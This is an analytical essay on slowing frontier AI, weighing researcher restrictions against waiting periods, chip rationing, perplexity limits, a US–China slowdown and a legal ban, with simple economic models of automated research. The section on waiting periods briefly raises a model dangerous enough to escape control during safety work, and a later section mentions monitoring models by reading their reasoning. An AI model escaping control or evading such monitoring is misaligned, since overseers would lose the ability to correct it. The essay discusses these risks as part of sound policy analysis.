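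Engineers at Anthropic ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but research involves more than code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding becomes eight times faster and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, they become about 2.83 (√8) times as productive. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* finds that this figure hardly changes for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. Kwa, the METR researcher who made this argument, says some colleagues disagree with it.

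In Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress is 1.77 times as fast when researchers work 2.83 times as fast with the same computers. METR's estimate implies that AI by itself multiplied Anthropic's overall pace by about 1.8. The match is partly luck, since all the inputs are rough, but it makes METR's figure more believable than the staff's.

As long as AI works as an assistant, it multiplies the output of whoever uses it. A company that loses a tenth of its researchers therefore slows down by the same proportion as it would without AI, but the delay is shorter because the research takes less time. In the earlier example, losing a tenth of all researchers delayed a system three years away by about a month. At twice the pace, the system would be 18 months away and the delay would be about two weeks.

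AI has also sped up research by far more than any likely restriction would slow it. By the same formulas, a company whose pace had doubled would have to lose about 83 per cent of its researchers to return to its old pace if all progress came from algorithms, and about 97 per cent if two-thirds of progress did.

### Research as a collection of tasks

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. To see what happens as that share grows, economists treat research as many tasks, such as writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. AI can do some of them, and the rest still need people.

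These tasks are complements, because a brilliant plan is useless if nobody runs the experiment. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Research output, R, is then the harmonic mean of the labour that goes into each task, an average that the most neglected tasks pull down sharply:

1/R = (1 − h)²/X + h²/L

Here h is the share of tasks that only people can do, L is the amount of human labour, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. People divide their time among the human-only tasks, so each task gets L/h.

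If AI labour is unlimited, X is infinite and the first term disappears, leaving R = L/h². When AI takes over half the tasks, output quadruples, because people can put twice as much effort into each task they still do, and those tasks make up only half the total. But output stays proportional to L, so halving the number of people halves output, even if they do only 1 per cent of the tasks.

AI labour isn't unlimited in practice, because each AI worker needs chips to run on. The last two columns of the table show what happens when a company has enough chips for AI labour worth four times its original human staff.

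| Tasks that need people | Output, unlimited AI | After losing half the people | Output, limited AI | After losing half the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 16 | 8 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 5 | 4.5 |
| None | No limit | No limit | 5 | 4.5 |

With limited AI labour, losing half the people reduces output by 44 per cent when people do half the tasks, but by only 10 per cent when they do a tenth. In the second case, there is so little AI labour per automated task that people go back to working alongside it on those tasks, and output is the sum of human and AI labour, L + X. The company is then short of researchers of any kind, and it can get more by buying chips.

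Once AI can do every task, human researchers only add to the total amount of labour. If a company's AI does 100 times as much work as its human staff, losing half the staff reduces its output by about 0.5 per cent. A visa cap would therefore have almost no effect at that stage.

Even while people remain essential, automation can quickly cancel the effect of a limit on human researchers. With unlimited AI labour, a company that loses half its people returns to its old output once the share of tasks that need people has fallen by 29 per cent, for example from 50 to 35 per cent. If that share halved every year, the company would recover in six months.

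Companies don't seem close to fully automating AI research. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If the last human tasks include choosing which experiments to run, the few people who do this well will become more valuable as AI takes over everything else. An organised refusal by them would then have more force than it would today.

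### Whether progress could speed itself up

A limit on human researchers can hold back AI only if companies need to hire more of them to keep accelerating progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the task model to look for the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

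In this model, AI progress helps research in two ways. AI can do a larger share of the tasks (capability), and each chip gets more work done on the tasks AI can already do (efficiency). Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, research is still limited by the tasks that need people, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

Progress can keep accelerating only if a doubling of the total research ever done more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on output, which was L/h² in the earlier example. Tadepalli estimates that the ceiling would double 3.45 times and AI labour 1.07 times, so both meet the condition, though AI labour only just does. These estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 0.60 to 8.22 doublings for the ceiling and from 0.45 to 2.52 for AI labour. In simulations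 that account for this uncertainty, runaway acceleration happens 49 per cent of the time.

The number of researchers doesn't appear in either condition, so in this model a labour restriction can delay a runaway acceleration but can't prevent one. Efficiency is also the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulations, so AI labour would usually be the scarce input, and limiting people would matter less as progress continued.

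Two assumptions make the model less reassuring for companies that hope to do without human researchers. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may hold research back however many AI researchers there are. He also assumes that the share of tasks only humans can do keeps shrinking towards zero. If AI never learned the last 5 per cent of tasks, and the elasticity were 0.5, research output could rise to at most 400 times its original level. Acceleration would eventually stop, and the ceiling would depend on how many human researchers remained.

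*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how strong the feedback is today. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. But the next improvement usually gets harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Acceleration sustains itself only if, after accounting for both effects, making algorithms 1 per cent better makes improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster.

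Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with fourfold at 15 per cent. The feedback therefore seemed too weak in September 2026, though it was getting stronger. The 9 per cent figure comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, a kind of evidence METR distrusts.

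METR's later finding that progress had doubled is consistent with this. Anthropic was hiring people and buying computers throughout the period, so its progress could speed up even if it would have slowed without the added staff and computers.

If the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, strict limits on both people and computers would gradually slow AI progress. Limiting people alone would do less, because companies could keep adding AI labour. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about these obstacles several times and isn't confident.

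### Whether expensive researchers speed up automation

A tax on researchers might make this worse by giving companies another reason to replace them. The economist Lant Pritchett has made this argument about other industries. He says that rich countries keep out people who would gladly drive lorries, and that the resulting shortage leads companies to use scarce engineering talent to develop self-driving lorries.

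Something similar happened on Californian farms after the United States ended the bracero programme for Mexican farm workers in 1964. Within a few years, growers of tomatoes for canning had switched to harvesting machines.

A tax on researchers would add little to AI companies' incentive to automate research. If a company employed 2,000 researchers at $500,000 each, automating a tenth of their work would save it $100 million a year. A yearly tax of $100,000 per researcher would raise the saving to $120 million. The extra $20 million is trivial beside what companies already spend to get ahead. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing and is spending massively on speeding up its own AI research. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, according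 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Companies want to automate research mainly to get better models sooner, and they would want that even if human researchers worked for nothing.

The comparison with farming also fails because tomato growers could buy a machine that someone else had designed, while AI companies need their own researchers to automate research. If a restriction removes a tenth of those researchers, each of the rest has to put 11 per cent more effort into automation to keep it on schedule.

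A strict cap or a mass walkout would push companies towards automation more strongly than a tax would, because they couldn't replace the missing researchers at any salary. Managers might then move staff from other research to automation, which would slow some work now but make later work faster. A drastic restriction that lasted only a year or two could therefore end just as the automation began to speed up research.

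### Making AI workers wait

Governments and companies can also restrict the research that AI does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait is separate from Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

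Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. One AI model can help build a second, which helps build a third. If each model has to wait 90 days before it starts helping, this sequence can produce at most about four new models a year, however fast they work. The limit is about six a year with a 60-day wait and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The wait also gives people time to study each model before it helps shape the next.

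In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, but says companies should slow down enough to navigate "this most treacherous stretch". A waiting period on using new models for research fits that aim because research continues with older ones.

For the same reason, it delays AI by less than its length suggests. Suppose building the next model takes 120 days with an old model's help, and a new model makes all research 1.5 times as fast. Safety researchers can use the new model from the first day. The last column shows the amount of safety research that people and AI complete before the next model is ready, in days of work at the old speed.

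| Wait | Days to build the next model | Delay | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | None | 120 |
| 14 days | 85 | 5 days | 127 |
| 60 days | 100 | 20 days | 150 |
| 90 days | 110 | 30 days | 165 |

Anthropic's own wait would add only 6 per cent to the safety work finished in time, while the 90-day version would add 38 per cent. A general visa cap could reduce that work.

The wait also has more effect as AI does more of the research. If the new model made research ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would delay the next model by 54 days instead of 20. The wait would still cause a delay when AI could do every task and limits on people no longer mattered.

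A waiting period puts companies that follow it at a disadvantage to those outside the rule. A developer that loses 30 days with each model would lose a six-month lead over an unrestricted rival after about six models. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that adopted a long wait alone could fall behind much sooner.

### The safety exemption and how to check it

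The exemption makes the wait useful, but it could also become a loophole. A new model working on alignment might discover a cheaper way to train models, and researchers would then know about it before the wait was over. Some work makes models both safer and more capable, and Anthropic currently decides for itself what counts as safety research.

Companies could exploit other gaps by using a model for capability research before its training had officially finished, or by releasing a series of small updates and arguing that none of them advanced the frontier. A law would therefore have to define when a model is finished and how much better it must be to count as new.

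Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days, recording which jobs used the new model or publishing the record. The essay does suggest that an outside evaluator could judge what counts as safety work. But Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the evaluators now inside AI companies aren't getting the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. METR had the same trouble when it tried to publish its findings. Checking how a company uses AI in its research would require access to the information it most wants to keep secret.

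But AI labour is easier to monitor than human labour in one respect. A frontier model runs on the company's computers, which can record each job, who started it and how much computing power it used, whereas nobody can keep such a record of what a human researcher thinks about. METR has already seen figures for Anthropic's spending on AI agents. An inspector could pick jobs from the waiting period at random and ask what they were for, without publishing anything about the research.

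The proposal has drawn criticism from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Le Pogam also expects the biggest companies to write the rules to suit themselves. Safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) think the proposal wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. The 90-day wait wouldn't limit how large a jump each new model makes, and it wouldn't help if a model were dangerous enough to escape control during its safety work.

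## How much of a delay lasts after a restriction ends?

American courts have already stopped the government from collecting the $100,000 visa fee. A new president could raise a visa cap, and researchers who had walked out could go back to work. If AI companies then made up all the lost progress, the restriction would not have delayed the dangerous system at all.

Some people worry that a restriction would create an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as idle chips or untried methods, that companies could quickly turn into more capable AI. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman gives two conditions for a restriction to cause rapid progress later. The restriction has to end suddenly (or companies have to find a way round it), and progress has to be able to catch up to where it would have been. There is no sudden jump if a government lifts the restriction gradually, and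 if progress only resumes at its old rate, a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind where it would have been.

Stein-Perlman thinks the truth about catching up lies somewhere between these extremes, but doesn't know where. We can write the uncertainty as:

lasting delay = time lost × (1 − c)

Here c is the share of the lost time that companies later recover. The time lost equals the length of the restriction only if progress stops completely. If progress continues at half speed, a two-year restriction sets it back by one year. The last two rows of the table use Greenblatt's formula and his assumption that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress.

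| Two-year restriction | Lasting delay if companies recover nothing | If they recover half | If they recover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development stops | 2 years | 1 year | None |
| Frontier development runs at half speed | 1 year | 6 months | None |
| Every frontier company loses half its researchers | Nearly 4 months | Nearly 2 months | None |
| Every frontier company loses a tenth of its researchers | 19 days | 10 days | None |

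Recovery takes time, so the delay also depends on when the dangerous system would have arrived. Suppose a company's research doubles every year because it keeps buying computers. It does 1 unit of research in the first year, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. A restriction halves its research in the second and third years, so it loses 3 units. A system due the day the restriction ends would arrive four and a half months late, because the company now does 8 units a year and needs that long to make up 3. A system due a year later would be just over two months late, and one due a year after that would be about five weeks late, because the company would make up the same 3 units at 16 and then 32 units a year.

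This company catches up because its supply of computers grew throughout the restriction. If its research had grown only because better AI was doing more of the work, the restriction would have slowed that growth too, and the company would have resumed where it left off. AI Impacts lists several such feedback loops. Better AI speeds up research, brings in revenue and investment, and attracts talented staff. Companies also learn from each training run how to do a larger one. Full recovery is therefore unlikely, and it should become even less likely as AI does more of the research.

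### What a labour restriction leaves to pile up

A cap on the size of training runs is the usual example of a policy that could create an overhang. Chips keep getting better and cheaper under the cap, and researchers keep improving their methods. When the cap ends, a company can soon start a much larger run with better methods. Some critics of caps also expect companies that can't use more computing power to look harder for methods that need less, and some of those methods might work even better in large runs. AI Impacts doubts this, because companies already have strong reasons to look for better methods.

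A restriction that slows growth in the supply of chips lets less build up for developers to use once it ends. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this case, assuming that better methods come from experiments and that experiments need computing power, so fewer new chips also mean fewer new methods. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take people.

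A labour restriction has a different effect from either. Chips keep accumulating, and companies use them for bigger training runs, serving customers and running AI workers. Meanwhile, the smaller staff finds fewer new methods. The overhang is mostly experiments that nobody has had time to design.

Suppose a company loses half its researchers and gets them all back two years later. By Greenblatt's formula, its algorithmic progress would immediately become 31 per cent faster, but this would only return it to the pace it would have had without the restriction. To catch up, it would have to go even faster. It might do so for a while, since the easiest discoveries would still be left to make and the researchers would have more computers to test them on.

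Making up for researchers kept out by a visa cap would be difficult, because the cap limits how many people can enter each year and raising it again doesn't bring in those it excluded. If an AI company normally gets 10 visas a year and the government halves the cap for two years, the company misses out on 10 researchers. When the cap is restored, the company gets 10 a year again but remains 10 short unless the government issues extra visas or the company finds people elsewhere. Ending a fee could have a quicker effect, because employers who had postponed hiring could all apply at once, although the cap would still limit how many succeeded. The effects of a walkout could end even faster if the researchers had stayed in the field.

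Researchers who had changed careers would also be out of date. Someone who left AI in the summer of 2024 would have missed the first reasoning models and most of the development of coding agents. They could easily catch up on some of this, but experienced researchers learned much of what they know about running large experiments by doing it. Students who had gone into medicine or physics instead might never move into AI, and training others to replace them would take years.

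All this makes recovery slower than after a cap on training runs, when the same staff can start using the extra chips straight away. Automation is the main reason to expect a larger jump. If companies respond to a severe shortage of researchers by automating more of their work, they will keep that automation when the researchers return. For a while, they could have as many people as before and more AI labour.

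A mild labour restriction probably wouldn't last long enough, or remove enough people, for this to matter. Ending it would cause a smaller jump than ending a training cap that had caused the same delay. The jump could be larger after a drastic labour restriction.

Longer restrictions don't always produce larger overhangs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* explains that chips improve partly because manufacturers make and sell so many of them. A five-year limit on research compute could reduce demand enough to slow that improvement, while a six-month pause would barely affect it. However, if the overhang does keep growing, reaching the forbidden level of capability gets cheaper, so more developers can break the rules and each has more to gain by doing so.

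### Early time and late time

A sudden jump in AI capabilities after a restriction ends could be more dangerous than steady progress, even if the most capable system arrives no sooner. AI Impacts compares two hypothetical cases: two years of steady progress, and two years of no progress followed by an instant jump to the same level. In the second case, researchers have no time to study the intermediate models and governments have none to react to them.

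The same reasoning can support a late restriction. Researchers can do more with extra time when they have better models to study and to help them, so a late delay could be valuable even if companies make up much of the lost time.

Both effects appear in the earlier example, where a dangerous system is three years away. Safety research completes 0.5 units a year during the first half of the capability work and 1.5 units a year during the second half, for a total of 3. Suppose all capability research stops for a year, and companies then make up some of the lost time by working at a faster, steady pace until they finish. The table shows how much safety research is complete when the system arrives.

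| One-year pause | Companies recover nothing | They recover half | They recover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Halfway through the capability work | 4.5 | 3.75 | 3 |

An early pause helps only if companies later make up less than half of the delay. If they make up more, less safety work gets finished than with no pause, because the pause trades late time for early time, which is less useful for safety work. A pause halfway through does no harm even if companies make up the whole delay.

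The early pause is less harmful if companies catch up quickly. If they recover the whole year by the halfway point, the second half takes as long as it would have without the pause, and safety researchers again finish 3 units. This is why *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns most strongly against ending a restriction shortly before the period when preparation is most useful.

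The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also thinks a slowdown is worth more late, when AI can help with alignment and government. In *How to pace the US frontier*, its researchers object that limiting companies to a constant share of their computing power for research would gain most of its time at relatively low levels of capability. Labour restrictions have this weakness too, and it gets worse as AI takes over research.

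But waiting for the best moment is risky. By the time everyone agrees it has come, companies may already have built something more dangerous, or the government may have changed its mind. The AI Futures Project also points out that introducing a restriction early gives officials practice and sets a precedent for stricter ones.

Poor security is another reason to slow down early. If Chinese spies can steal an American company's best model, racing ahead gives China a better model to steal. Using the extra time to improve security could even increase the American lead, so slowing down early may have benefits beyond the safety research done in that time.

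### Anthropic's six-week delay

In one real example, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The aim was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

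Research on better methods and work on existing models continued. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved staff between teams. Dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run models, had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following. The company was also setting up tightly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

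Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are close together. But it may barely delay the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of that effect as two to three days.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI progress might speed itself up. The model combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. People, AI systems and experiments improve the software, and better AI then does more of the research. The simulation follows this process up to milestones such as AI that can do all AI research, or nearly all white-collar work. The forecasters vary their assumptions and report the median result, but the results vary widely.

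In this kind of model, delaying one training run makes little difference because research continues. Researchers have to use a less capable AI model for several weeks because the next one is late, but they keep finding better methods, which they can use in the delayed run and every later one. In the formula for lasting delay, a lasting delay of two to three days out of 42 means recovering 93 to 95 per cent of the lost time, although most of this is progress that Anthropic never lost.

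So Amodei and Lifland could both be right. If Anthropic releases a model six weeks late, it might lose customers and part of its lead, while the date when AI can do all AI research hardly changes. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's separate 14-day wait before using new models for research would delay that date by about two weeks if the company kept the policy.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The model may also leave out the effect of moving staff. Suppose Anthropic has 2,000 capability researchers and 100 of them spend a year on safety instead. Greenblatt's formula implies that the company's overall progress would slow by about 1.3 per cent, or nearly five days over the year. This is more than the estimated effect of postponing the training run, and the move would also add to safety research. The number of capability researchers is a guess,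 but moving a modest number of people may matter as much as the publicised training delay.

Lifland also thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States can't slow down for that long alone because its lead over China is too short. He wants to pause AI research and development itself as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Anthropic's delay sets progress back so little mainly because research continues during it. A pause would stop that research, though chips would still accumulate.

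Other critics question whether the training delay is real. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training actually starts. The company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. That makes the delay more believable, since false statements in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, but it also means the November announcement wasn't a new sacrifice. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected serious harm, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

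Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its computers for their later training stages, in which case the pause would be part of its normal cycle. Another reader replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. According to Amodei, outside evaluators had already begun working inside Anthropic before he announced the pause. They might be able to check the original schedule and find out what the computers did during the pause.

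## Are there better ways to slow AI than restricting labour?

People who want AI to slow down have proposed several measures that don't depend on making researchers scarcer. All of them have faults, so a labour restriction needs comparing with them rather than with an ideal. Five questions help:

1. Does the measure bind the frontier companies?
2. Does it spare safety research?
3. Can outsiders check whether companies comply?
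4. Can a government reverse it if it turns out to be a mistake?
5. What else does it harm?

A general visa cap does badly on most of these criteria. It affects few frontier researchers, also turns away safety researchers, and hurts employers outside AI. Compliance is easy to check, though, because the government issues the visas.

### Limits on chips and computing power

A government could ration computing power instead of restricting labour. It would first have to find out where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists one set of rules for tracking them. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Officials could then limit those runs,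 or the share of chips that companies use for research.

By Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute slows algorithmic progress by 27 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for halving the number of researchers. Chip limits also slow the growth of training runs and the supply of automated workers, so they would still slow progress if AI did most of the research.

Safety researchers need chips too, but officials can protect their supply. Suppose a company uses 90 units of computing power for capability research and 10 for safety, and a rule cuts its total to 60. If the safety team keeps its 10 units, capability research falls from 90 units to 50, a cut of 44 per cent.

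A fixed limit on training calculations goes out of date as methods improve. Anthropic has proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Anthropic therefore wants to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on what models can do.

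Some critics call chip registration the start of an Orwellian state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates Xanax, an anxiety drug, in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and a month's supply still costs about $14. The comparison answers complaints about paperwork well, but the proposed rules also include software that would eventually let either the American or the Chinese government halt the chips at any time. Xanax regulation gives no foreign government control like this over the drug. If hospitals and power grids depended on those chips, whoever controlled the software would have a great deal of power.

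### Making capability wait for safety

Amodei would let development continue until a model reaches a set level of capability, then block further training or release until safety and security catch up. This is one of five principles for American legislation that Amodei published in November 2026. The others are risk assessments, compulsory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits, such as waiting periods, on AI that builds its own successors. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators could block either step.

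Others had already suggested similar thresholds. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) proposed that companies watch for early signs that AI was greatly speeding up AI research, and pause if those signs appeared before protections were in place.

A threshold like this spares safety research, because researchers can keep studying existing models. Unlike a visa cap, it also rewards companies that fund this research.

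Someone has to do the measuring, however, and Mowshowitz doubts that a law could demand risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a separate policy for its own use. The critic Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that the latest version of that policy also dropped the company's promises to slow or stop on its own when it can't show that the risks are acceptable.

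Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A slowdown on its terms could protect its lead. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough, so he wants a law. But because the companies see new models first, officials would still depend heavily on them to say where dangerous capability begins.

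### A limit based on predicting text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the industry to base its limits on one number. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes using perplexity, a version of pretraining loss based on how well a model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

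p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the actual first token, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on. A perfect predictor would score 0. The middle column below converts OpenAI's scores into the average probability (geometric mean) the model assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw at that level |
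|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet reached |

Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks AI could produce a sudden surge of better pretraining methods as soon as 2027. He wants companies to agree on a score they won't pass until they reach a stated safety milestone, such as developing a successor to today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He hasn't named the first limit or a date for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

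A limit on computing power goes out of date when methods improve, but this one doesn't, because better methods lower the score. It also works the same way whether people or AI systems find the methods.

But perplexity doesn't measure changes made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Reasoning models arrived in that time, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

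Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Du et al. (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss did equally well on a range of tasks, and that some abilities appeared only below a certain loss. That supports Pachocki, but those models shared the same data, architecture and way of splitting text into tokens, unlike models from rival companies. OpenAI's published scores come from predicting its own private code, which competitors can't use as a test. A shared limit would need text that no company had trained on and an inspector to run the test.

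### Why companies can't simply agree

Competition law is an obstacle to a voluntary limit. Agreements between rivals to hold back better products harm customers, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements. An agreement to hire fewer researchers would face the same problem. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Within a week, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement.

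A statute would largely solve this antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that companies should meanwhile set standards together, since laws take time. The legally safest standards are probably those that leave companies free to compete, such as standards for testing models. A shared limit on capability would slow AI the most, but it is also the most likely to be challenged in court.

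### A joint slowdown with China

None of these measures binds China unless China joins. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes how it might, in a scenario called Plan A that is meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes three steps for achieving this. First, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few factories make them. Second, they trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. Third, they move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

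ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out a timetable for the United States and China. In 2029, they stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. From 2030 to 2035, they let AI rise gradually to the level of the best human experts. They then hold it there until 2039 while researchers learn to train honest AI and verify that it is safe. They loosen the limit from 2040.

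The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It thinks a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, but this assumes that training methods improve slowly. If methods keep becoming six times as efficient each year, as they do now, then in a little over two years 1.5 per cent of a country's chips could train what all of them can train today. Plan A would also make all AI research public, so people running a secret project could read it.

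For this reason and others, its supporters don't expect the deal to last for decades. Arms treaties tend to break down, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted little more than two years. Better chips and methods would also eventually let a university laboratory build dangerous AI, and inspectors can't watch every laboratory.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, self-interest and greed. The early signs are poor. Trump and the Chinese government both rejected Amodei's much milder proposal, and Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. But the US and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

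Two governments that controlled nearly all advanced computing could also abuse it. *The Pacing of the Frontier* concedes that any deliberate slowdown gives some group of people a way to steer AI's future, but says the task is to find the best way of doing it. The AI Futures Project argues that the race carries a greater risk of abuse, since it could leave a handful of people in charge of the only superintelligent AI. Plan A tries to spread power by letting dozens of companies in many countries catch up, which lowers the risk of tyranny but makes the plan harder to police.

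### A legal ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The main objection is in the title of an article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A long list of forbidden traits would ban useful models that already exist, but shortening it would let companies build systems just short of superintelligence. In November, Casar called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

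A ban would restrict American companies more than any other measure here, but it wouldn't restrict foreign companies. Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because of authoritarian rivals. WPXI also quotes him as saying that AI has great benefits and that he believes it is possible to build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined. If he would, his dispute with the bill's supporters is mostly about China; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous AI is, which a treaty wouldn't resolve.

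### Moving researchers instead of taxing them

Another option is to change what researchers work on. For example, staff at Anthropic, including some of its senior technical leaders, recently transferred to safety and security.

Suppose a company has 2,000 capability researchers and 300 safety researchers, and would finish 3 units of safety work before a dangerous system arrives. If a tax or visa limit removes 100 people from the two groups in proportion to their size, the company finishes slightly less than 3 units under Greenblatt's formula. If 100 people move from capability to safety instead, it finishes about 3.4. Either change slows overall progress by only about 1 per cent, so almost all of the gain from moving people comes from the added safety work.

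This is probably too generous, because someone who has spent years speeding up training runs may take months to become useful in alignment. The company can also hire replacements for the people who moved. But nobody loses a job or a visa, and nobody has a reason to move abroad.

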